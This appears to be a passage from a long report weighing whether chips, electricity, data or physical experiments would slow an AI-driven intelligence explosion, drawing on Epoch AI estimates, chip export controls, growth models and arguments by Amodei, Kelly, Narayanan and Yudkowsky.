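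The number falls quickly if the model has to think at length. If it writes a hundred fragments of private reasoning for every fragment of useful work, the same chips get only a hundredth as much done. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a large new workforce of AI researchers would have to take chips from customers or experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments limit research, and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a laboratory should run no copies and spend the compute on experiments. That goes too far, because copies could also write code and catch mistakes before an experiment wastes chip time. Still, the argument shows why a laboratory with enough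 chips for a million copies might choose to run fewer.

### More code and better AI

If typing is the slow part of making software, that part has largely gone. Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds from the filing that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, although people were still directing the development of the models.

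The figure had been about eight in the second quarter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If code were a good measure of progress, and the company counted it the same way both times, Anthropic's research would have gone more than five times as fast in the summer as in the spring, which is hard to believe. Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

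Lines of code differ enormously in value. A ten-line change to a training program might double algorithmic efficiency, while a million lines of product code might not affect it. Sometimes the best change is to delete code. Writing code is also only one part of research. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for writing code and six for running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding 45 times as fast, the four days shrink to about two hours, but the project still takes just over six days. That makes the project about 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

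OpenAI has said much the same about the activity of its own AI agents. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes the company as expecting that "the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". A person still had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Lanier's worry also applies here. He thought that some of the habits that make software worse might persist "even if non-human agents were writing the code", and if there is 45 times as much code, somebody has to maintain it all. But he blamed much of the trouble on programmers who had no time to plan ahead, and a company with thousands of copies of a good programmer can assign some of them to clean up the code.

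Research may still be speeding up. Europa Press reports that Anthropic thinks it could very soon reach what its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic bases this judgment on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models rather than current ones. It also warns investors that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might not recognize a sharp acceleration until after it has happened.

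## The case that chips and electricity set the pace

Claude may write most of Anthropic's code, but the company still has to wait for chips, as every AI developer does. Some researchers think hardware has always set the pace of AI progress. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as their authors get access to faster computers. That would explain why AI disappointed people for so long. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but laboratories used the savings to give each researcher a separate machine, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, which Moravec considered barely enough to match an insect. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 million times as much computing power, based on what a program would need to do the work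 of the retina. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more broadly that general methods run on far more compute eventually beat programs built on researchers' own knowledge. That knowledge helped for a while in chess, Go, speech and vision, but in each field the winning methods were mainly search and learning. Sutton's examples come from decades when computing got steadily cheaper, which favoured methods that could use more of it. They are weaker evidence about a world with a fixed stock of chips. Search and learning are also software that people had to invent.

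Recent growth rates fit the hardware view reasonably well. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together these produce nearly four doublings of effective compute a year, a little over two from added compute and the rest from algorithms. If compute stopped growing, the simplest guess is that progress would continue at less than half its present rate. People who hold the hardware view expect a larger slowdown, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips.

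### From a design to a working chip

A few companies, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design AI chips, but almost none of them make their own. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), they send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon with ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, builds them.

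The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and in late 2025 that was probably memory. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of these industries.

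Processors are less scarce than the memory and packaging that AI chips also need. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. If the memory and packaging were available, TSMC could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer phone processors, without waiting for a new factory.

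CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that by May 2026, chip production was limiting the growth of AI compute. Demand had outrun many manufacturers' forecasts, and new capacity takes years to build.

### How long the hardware takes

A developer who needs only a little more compute can rent it within days. The wait gets longer as the order gets larger, because a big enough order requires someone to build something first. Epoch AI gives these rough estimates:

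| What has to happen | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
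| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, much of it spent waiting for equipment, because ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install them and raise the share of chips that work. A new factory in the United States usually takes about two and a half years to build, and permits and preparation can add several more years.

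Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expects this to slow growth because investors would rather expand in stages, checking whether each one is profitable, than risk everything at once. When a stage takes longer to build, they wait longer before funding the next. In mid-2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that rate continued, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the growing delays would push this back to around 2035. Epoch AI admits that the effect could be only half as large.

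A slowdown of this kind was hard to see by late 2026. Epoch AI found that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though that average includes an exceptional surge in 2023. According to newer Epoch AI figures, the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold that year and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If this continues, total capacity will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

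The world's stock of chips can triple in a year even though a chip factory takes four years to build, because the projects overlap and each generation of chips does more than the last. A manufacturer that starts a factory every year will, after the first four years, also open one every year. The long lead time mainly prevents manufacturers from responding quickly to something unexpected. If an AI system began to improve rapidly next January, most of the chips that arrived over the following two years would come from factories that already existed or were nearly finished. The stock would keep growing at about its old rate, however much anyone was willing to pay.

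Some steps can go much faster than usual. Elon Musk's xAI built the first Colossus data centre in Memphis, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Even the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. No chip factory has sped up nearly as much.

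### Money and neighbours

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was about $600 billion, and that the whole supply chain was spending about $1 trillion. Much of this money pays for groundwork for later years rather than compute for the same year.

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to maintain the pace of spending. But Epoch's August case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, which is consistent with the reports of companies that have the money but can't get the chips.

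Spending on this scale is good evidence that the companies expect more compute to be profitable. It is weaker evidence that research needs the compute, because many of the new chips will be used to run models for customers rather than to train models or test ideas.

Local opposition can also stop a project that has both money and chips. By early 2025, Data Center Watch, a group that tracks such disputes, had counted about $18 billion of blocked American data centre projects and another $46 billion of delayed ones. Residents often have good reasons to object. xAI powered its first Colossus data centre with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. For the second site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the company put its turbines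 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. A developer can often move a rejected project elsewhere, so a rejection delays the project but may hardly change the total built nationwide.

### Electricity

Every arithmetic operation on a chip uses energy, in practice far more than the minimum that physics requires. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full load the equipment would use

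1,037 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 9.1 million megawatt-hours,

or 9.1 terawatt-hours a year. This equals the yearly consumption of about 860,000 average American households, and cooling comes on top.

The electricity is still cheap compared with the chips. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 9.1 terawatt-hours cost about $900 million. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put the yearly rent for a gigawatt of AI compute at $10 billion to $13 billion, so electricity makes up less than a tenth of the rent. A company that can afford the chips can also pay well above the usual price for power.

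Getting the power to the site is harder. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) identifies grid connections as the bottleneck and explains that developers get around it by generating their own power on site, usually from natural gas. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. If that continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the average of 120 gigawatts that American industry used in 2025. A single training run could need 10 gigawatts, more than the largest American power plant can produce, although a developer could spread the run over several sites joined by fibre-optic cable.

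Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage to supply enough electricity. Its generation has barely grown for decades, but demand had barely grown either, so the past is a poor guide to how fast supply could grow. The grid also has spare capacity outside its busiest hours. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25 percent, by partly shutting down at peak times, the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Operators would already be doing this if the technical difficulties weren't considerable.

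More efficient chips also help, but not enough to reduce total electricity use. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, and the industry has used such gains to run more computation. Better software similarly cuts the energy needed to reach a given ability, but developers then train larger models.

But none of these delays would stop an intelligence explosion on chips that are already running, because those chips already have their buildings and power. To rule out such an explosion, proponents of the hardware view must also claim that developers can't find or use much better software without more chips. China is the nearest thing to a test of this claim, because capable developers there have been short of chips for years.

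### What the chip controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though the rules have changed several times. The United States and its allies also restrict the equipment and memory China would need to make equivalent chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

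The best Chinese models are nonetheless only some months behind the best American ones. If ability depended on compute alone, and Chinese developers had a seventh as much as American ones, their models would be about 20 to 26 months behind. That is how long everyone's compute would take to grow sevenfold if it grew between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold a year. The actual gap is smaller, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way.

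Good research is part of the explanation. SemiAnalysis describes Chinese companies that have adapted to scarce hardware by running models more efficiently, for instance by processing many requests together. But the national shares are also a poor measure of the compute a Chinese developer can use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese developers also rent Nvidia chips abroad. And a follower needs less compute than a leader, because it can read published methods, avoid known dead ends, and train its models on the output of stronger ones. The small gap is therefore good evidence that software can partly make up for missing hardware when someone else is ahead, but a software intelligence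 explosion would have to advance the frontier with nobody ahead to copy.

Other evidence from China supports the case for hardware. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei's chips delayed training of the next model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and that DeepSeek's models still produce most of their text on Western hardware. But some of the delay may have been a software problem, because switching to unfamiliar chips also means rewriting and debugging the programs that run on them.

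Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips have. Huawei's own data centre in Inner Mongolia illustrates how far the hardware trails. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute, and Huawei's site needs about two and a half times as much power and money per H100-equivalent. Huawei's main limit is memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories increase production. Despite years of government effort and strong demand, Huawei still can't quickly get around a shortage of one component.

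### When hardware joins the loop

This report has so far treated hardware as something the AI has to wait for. Loosemore and Goertzel thought an AI could also work on the hardware, and economists have since included this possibility in their growth models. Better AI can then lead to still better AI in three ways, with very different delays.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, and these produce better AI on the chips already in place. Each cycle takes weeks or months because it requires experiments and a new training run. In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more computation per dollar or per watt. Existing factories can often make the new chips, but production still takes months. Human engineers have doubled performance per dollar about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Even a much better chip takes over gradually, because the old ones remain useful.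 Epoch AI found that developers typically still train leading models on a chip design nearly four years after its release.

In the chip-production loop, AI earns money or makes the economy more productive, and the proceeds pay for more chips, factories and power stations. This is the slowest of the three loops, with delays of up to five years, although robots might shorten construction. It has arguably started, since AI companies already spend their income on compute. But it can't grow much faster than the economy for long. Epoch AI estimates that computing infrastructure made up 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 20 percent in four years, and further growth at that pace would soon depend on AI making the whole economy larger. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that power, capital or general economic growth may come to limit compute.

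*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. But new ideas also get harder to find. If the loops together are stronger than these diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising. An explosion that software could not sustain by itself might therefore still happen with help from hardware. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and just 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity, in the mathematical sense of infinite output, within six years.

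In this model, automating a task in hardware research does several times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that this is because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware than in other sectors. Hardware could therefore be both the slowest part of the process and one of the strongest drivers of growth. This fits poorly with the software-only claim and with the view that hardware only slows growth.

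The six-year figure is not a forecast, because the simulation leaves out bottlenecks. When AI takes over some tasks in the simulation, the tasks that only people can do never slow overall progress. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter in reality, though they show that automation can overcome them if it spreads to new tasks fast enough. They also say that physical limits on building compute will affect the pace, and that growth just above the explosive threshold could take many decades to run away.

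Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if every round of improvement includes a fixed delay, ability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the gains in each round. How much the delay slows growth depends on its length. In Yudkowsky's old series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability reaches infinity after four years. If each doubling also required three months of chip production, ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would take six and a half years. Ability would then keep doubling about every three months, too fast for most people to follow. If each doubling instead had to wait four years for a new factory, the same increase would take about 44 years.

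## The case that data and physical experiments set the pace

Developers with unlimited chips and electricity could still lack the data they need. A computer can rearrange the information it holds very quickly, but patients have to take a new drug before anyone can measure how often it damages their livers. Some critics therefore expect data and experiments to set the pace of progress, however good the software becomes.

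Information theory has an exact version of this point, the data-processing inequality. If a computer processes a record of an event without observing anything further, the result can't contain more information about the event than the record did. For example, suppose a friend rolls a die in another room and sends a note with the single word "even". One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The roll has six equally likely results, which amount to about 2.6 bits, and the note supplies exactly one. No computer can work out from the note whether the number was 2, 4 or 6, because the note doesn't contain the other 1.6 bits.

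The inequality is a theorem, so defenders of the software-only claim can't dispute it. But a record may contain far more information than anyone has yet extracted, and better software could extract the rest. Some problems also need no record of the world. The clues in a sudoku already determine the solution, so a solver needs time rather than more clues. The disagreement is over how much of the progress toward a Singularity needs only more computation, like the sudoku, and how much needs new data, like the die.

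### Is better software really better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that better data explain much of the progress people credit to better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he objects that forecasters usually count all AI progress that doesn't come from added compute as "algorithmic progress". He compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, a Chinese model released in 2025. Qwen3 performs vastly better, but he considers the two models' designs and training methods practically identical and attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from enormous quantities of synthetic data, which is text written by another model, including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions much like those in the usual tests.

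People produce some of the better data. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data, at about $1 billion each, most of it from AI developers. The companies use this money to pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Developers also pay for replicas of websites and other software in which a model can practise. This effort made Millidge expect powerful AI slightly later, because he thinks a system that could really learn for itself wouldn't need so much handmade material.

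He offered no detailed evidence, but he proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and the newest data together cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. That is well short of the 44-fold cut expected from multiplying the two separate gains, so either the two kinds of improvement overlap or the estimates are rough.

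The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. Its largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, 600,000 times fewer than the 17-day run in the earlier example. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, so careful filtering helps it a great deal, but a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Newer recipes may also have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since older recipes tended to fail at that size. An experiment with small models can't measure that benefit.

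Even if Millidge is right about the largest models too, his argument weakens the software-only claim less than it first seems to, because Eth and Davidson already count data as software. Most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same public archive of the web, so the gains came from choosing better pages rather than from new observations. The article mentions AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could do such work by testing which selections produce better models. The experts' answers, however, contain knowledge that the models lacked, and people can write them only so fast.

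### The remaining stock of text

Developers can't keep choosing better pages from the same archive forever. The 2019 collection in the experiment held about 9 billion word fragments. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that all the usable public text written by people came to about 300 trillion fragments, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* puts the text used to train the largest models at hundreds of trillions of fragments, which would mean developers are already close to the limit. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in slides for a World Bank conference, "Learning from the internet is over." He thinks AI now has to learn by doing.

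Better algorithms can ease the data shortage. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of high-quality data among the things that could hold back AI, but they also cite earlier research in which most algorithmic progress let models learn more from each piece of data. If that continues, models will get more out of the same stock of text every year. Further gains seem likely, since a person learns to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a model reads.

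Synthetic data can help too. One use is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. But distillation requires training the larger model first. By the data-processing inequality, text that a model writes without consulting anything new can't contain more information about the world than the model already had. The model can still make that information much easier to learn from, for instance by turning scattered remarks on a hundred web pages into one clear explanation. It will also copy its own mistakes into the new text unless something catches them.

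### Tasks that a computer can check

On some tasks, a computer can catch the mistakes by itself. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself, given little more than the rules. The rules determine who won each game, so the program could produce as many correctly labelled games as its chips could play. Developers give language models practice tasks that work similarly, and researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning.

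Suppose a model solves one type of hard problem once in a hundred attempts. In a thousand attempts, about ten will probably be right, and a checking program can pick them out. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to those ten, and the model might succeed once in twenty attempts the next time. The method fails if the model never succeeds, because there is nothing to strengthen. Millidge thinks this is partly why the method began to work on language models only recently, after ordinary training had made them good enough to succeed occasionally. It also uses a lot of compute, since most attempts fail. Replacing human text with checked attempts therefore relieves a shortage of data but requires more chips.

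The mathematics of 2026 shows how far this kind of work can go. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic announced its own refutation and said that an internal model had found the central algorithm without human input. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the advantage of quantum computers, with a proof its research system found on the third day of a run. Also in November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI.

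Nobody had to measure anything to settle these questions. The definitions and axioms that decide the Riemann hypothesis had been available for generations, and mathematicians lacked only the right chain of reasoning. This is strong evidence that more intelligence alone can produce important discoveries. It isn't evidence that AI can settle every such question quickly, since P versus NP, perhaps the best-known problem in computer science, was still open at the end of November. It also has little bearing on questions whose answers a program can't check, as it can check a proof in minutes. Verifying a treatment for dementia, for example, requires patients.

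### Narrow and broad capabilities

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more efficient algorithms improve both narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. But only the narrow capabilities feed back into better algorithms, so only they count toward the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

Whether the broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over to them, and on whether that share shrinks over time. In the earlier example, efficiency doubles six times in 21 months. If every doubling raises the narrow capabilities by 30 percent, they end up 4.8 times as high as they began. If the first doubling also raises the broad capabilities by 30 percent, but the percentage gain halves with each later doubling, they end up only 1.7 times as high, and further doublings would add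 almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of data about practical work could have this effect. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, so the narrow capabilities could plausibly pull ahead.

They admit that such a clean division is a strong simplification. The narrow capabilities would probably include other tasks that are easy to check, such as much of programming and mathematics, which have economic value of their own. Progress could also spill over into harder tasks later. More economic activity would also generate more data, which could relieve the shortage. Still, their model helps to locate the dispute. A lack of data about the outside world might do little to stop an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but is a much more serious obstacle to the transformation Kurzweil predicted.

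### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote *Thinkism* (2008) for his blog, The Technium, in response to a scenario from the Singularity Institute. In the scenario, an AI more intelligent than any person takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it has worked out how proteins fold, and it orders proteins by email from several laboratories. They arrive within two days and assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better ones. Kelly thought "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He used the word thinkism for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without further work in the world.

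His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the necessary facts. Experiments would supply those facts, but experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a more intelligent experimenter can't make a cell's metabolism run faster. A computer can run a simulated cell as fast as its chips allow, but somebody still has to compare the simulation with real cells, and that means waiting for the real cells. Similarly, he thinks physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

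The remark about physicists goes too far, because better physicists might notice something in the data that earlier colliders already produced. The scenario he attacked has also held up better in one respect than he expected. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and it can make a prediction in minutes or hours where a laboratory might need months. It didn't lead to self-assembling machines two days later, but it did replace a great many experiments. It could do so only after experimenters had spent about fifty years measuring the roughly 170,000 structures it learned from.

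In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later and shorter version on The Technium, Kelly adds that science also depends on imagination and persistence. This point is weaker than his argument about the lack of data, since a machine could have both qualities, but more intelligence alone can't supply the missing data.

### Amodei's limits

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads Anthropic, reaches a more precise and more hopeful conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He thinks people should ask how much extra intelligence would help with each task and what else the task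 needs, and he lists five other things that tasks can need.

| Limit | Amodei's example | What more intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Find ways to use cells in a dish instead of live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little data to choose between them | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
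| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that pull on one another move chaotically | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Improve the trials, or make some of them unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Complexity differs from a simple lack of data because tiny errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose the error in a forecast grows tenfold every five days. Then measurements a thousand times as accurate keep the forecast useful for only 15 more days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 15. Better software can't do much about this, because the errors start in the measurements.

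Amodei expects AI to get around many of the other limits gradually, so they would hold it back most at first. He predicts that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and it seems that more ingenuity could have produced most of them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took them about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.

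That is good evidence that more intelligence would help biology a lot. But it may be biased because Amodei chose discoveries that had already succeeded. An idea that looks obvious in hindsight may have had many equally attractive alternatives at the time, and only experiments could have shown which were wrong.

He is even open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he very much doubts that anyone could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to be done one after another. Suppose a cure requires six rounds of animal experiments, each designed from the results of the last, and each round takes four months. The cure will take at least two years, however fast the scientists think. But a thousand teams of AI scientists, each working on a different cure, could finish them all in the same two years. AI could therefore increase the number of discoveries per year far more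 than it shortens any single project.

Amodei adds in a footnote that AI would probably keep improving itself quickly, but that bottlenecks other than intelligence would make the effect outside AI smaller than people imagine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be so confident that a much more intelligent AI would find no way around these bottlenecks. The doubt is reasonable, but the commenter doesn't name a particular way around them.

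### Learning from real use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical than Amodei. They separate AI methods, such as language models, from the products people build with them and from the slow spread of those products through the economy. They think each stage has its own speed limit. They write that their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in methods arbitrarily, so it directly challenges the idea that fast software is enough.

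They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved in a loop in which a better system produced better data, which in turn improved the system. AlphaZero could lose games without harming anyone, and its loop took hours. The cars' loop took over two decades because a crash can kill somebody, so a developer could put a car into harder traffic only after it had become safe enough in easier traffic. Some of that time was also due to the early cars' much worse software and slower chips, so a more capable AI might have needed fewer rounds of testing.

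Much useful knowledge has also never been written down. People in a company know which supplier is unreliable and which rule everybody ignores, and an AI would have to learn such things separately in each workplace. Many organizations won't share their data with AI companies, and privacy laws forbid some sharing. Learning about economic policy or new medicines may require experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict.

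Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a program from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. The case shows why real use matters, but it's weaker evidence about a highly intelligent AI, which might have spotted the flaw by reading the list of inputs.

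The most important question here may be how well AI's skills carry over from tasks that are easy to practise to those that aren't. Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, agree on this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra asks what would happen if an AI trained on games, code and simulations became good at messy tasks that it had hardly practised. Narayanan replies that this would count against his speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the matter, because mathematics is also easy to practise and errors in it do no harm. Cotra worries more that AI companies might apply their systems almost entirely to making better AI, and that the rest of the world would then feel the effects late and all at once. The slow loops that Narayanan describes wouldn't prevent that, since most of them lie outside the companies.

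### How few observations would be enough?

Yudkowsky instead answers people who stress data by arguing that scientists use the data they have very badly. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), people receive a signal from space at one bit per second. After about five hours they notice that it is approximately repeating, guess that it contains pictures, and test the guess against the pattern of small differences. According to a LessWrong summary, the moral is that a large team of physicists and codebreakers could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Yudkowsky goes further and writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation, though perhaps not the most likely one.

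In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist calls this passage wrong, or at least misleading. A rough calculation supports the objection. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's and Newton's predictions differ by about one part in a billion. A webcam picture with a thousand rows of dots locates the apple to about one part in a thousand, which is a million times too coarse to show the difference. The superintelligence might still think of Einstein's theory, but the three frames would give it no reason to prefer that theory to Newton's, which is simpler and fits them equally well.

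Einstein's own case gives some support to both sides. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Einstein explained the excess in 1915 without any new observations, so important evidence for his theory had been available for over fifty years before anyone thought of it. This fits Yudkowsky's argument. But the discrepancy is so small that astronomers had needed many decades of careful measurements to find it. In 1919, astronomers travelled to photograph a solar eclipse because they wanted a test of the theory that didn't depend on facts Einstein already knew.

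The team in Yudkowsky's story also has a large advantage because its members already know physics, mathematics and how pictures work. People learned much of that through earlier experiments, so the team needs few new observations. An AI that has read the scientific literature has the same advantage, so Yudkowsky is probably right that it could learn much faster from each experiment than people do. But when existing observations don't answer a question, such as how a new molecule behaves in a human body, the AI would have to wait for new experimental results, as people do.

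### Is science short of talent or short of time?

Loosemore and Goertzel accept that some experiments might be impossible to hurry, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month. But they doubt that such experiments limit science at present. They write that laboratories complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If science is short of talent, it would be an odd coincidence if it had also reached the fastest possible speed of experiment, so they argue that more researchers would find quicker methods. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, a researcher might get the same information from a clever experiment on a microscopic scale.

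People who run laboratories well will usually feel short of both researchers and experiments, because a sensible director divides the budget between them until another dollar would do equally well on either. If the researchers spent most of their time waiting for results, the director would hire fewer of them and buy more equipment. Complaints about salaries therefore don't show how much faster science would go if researchers cost nothing.

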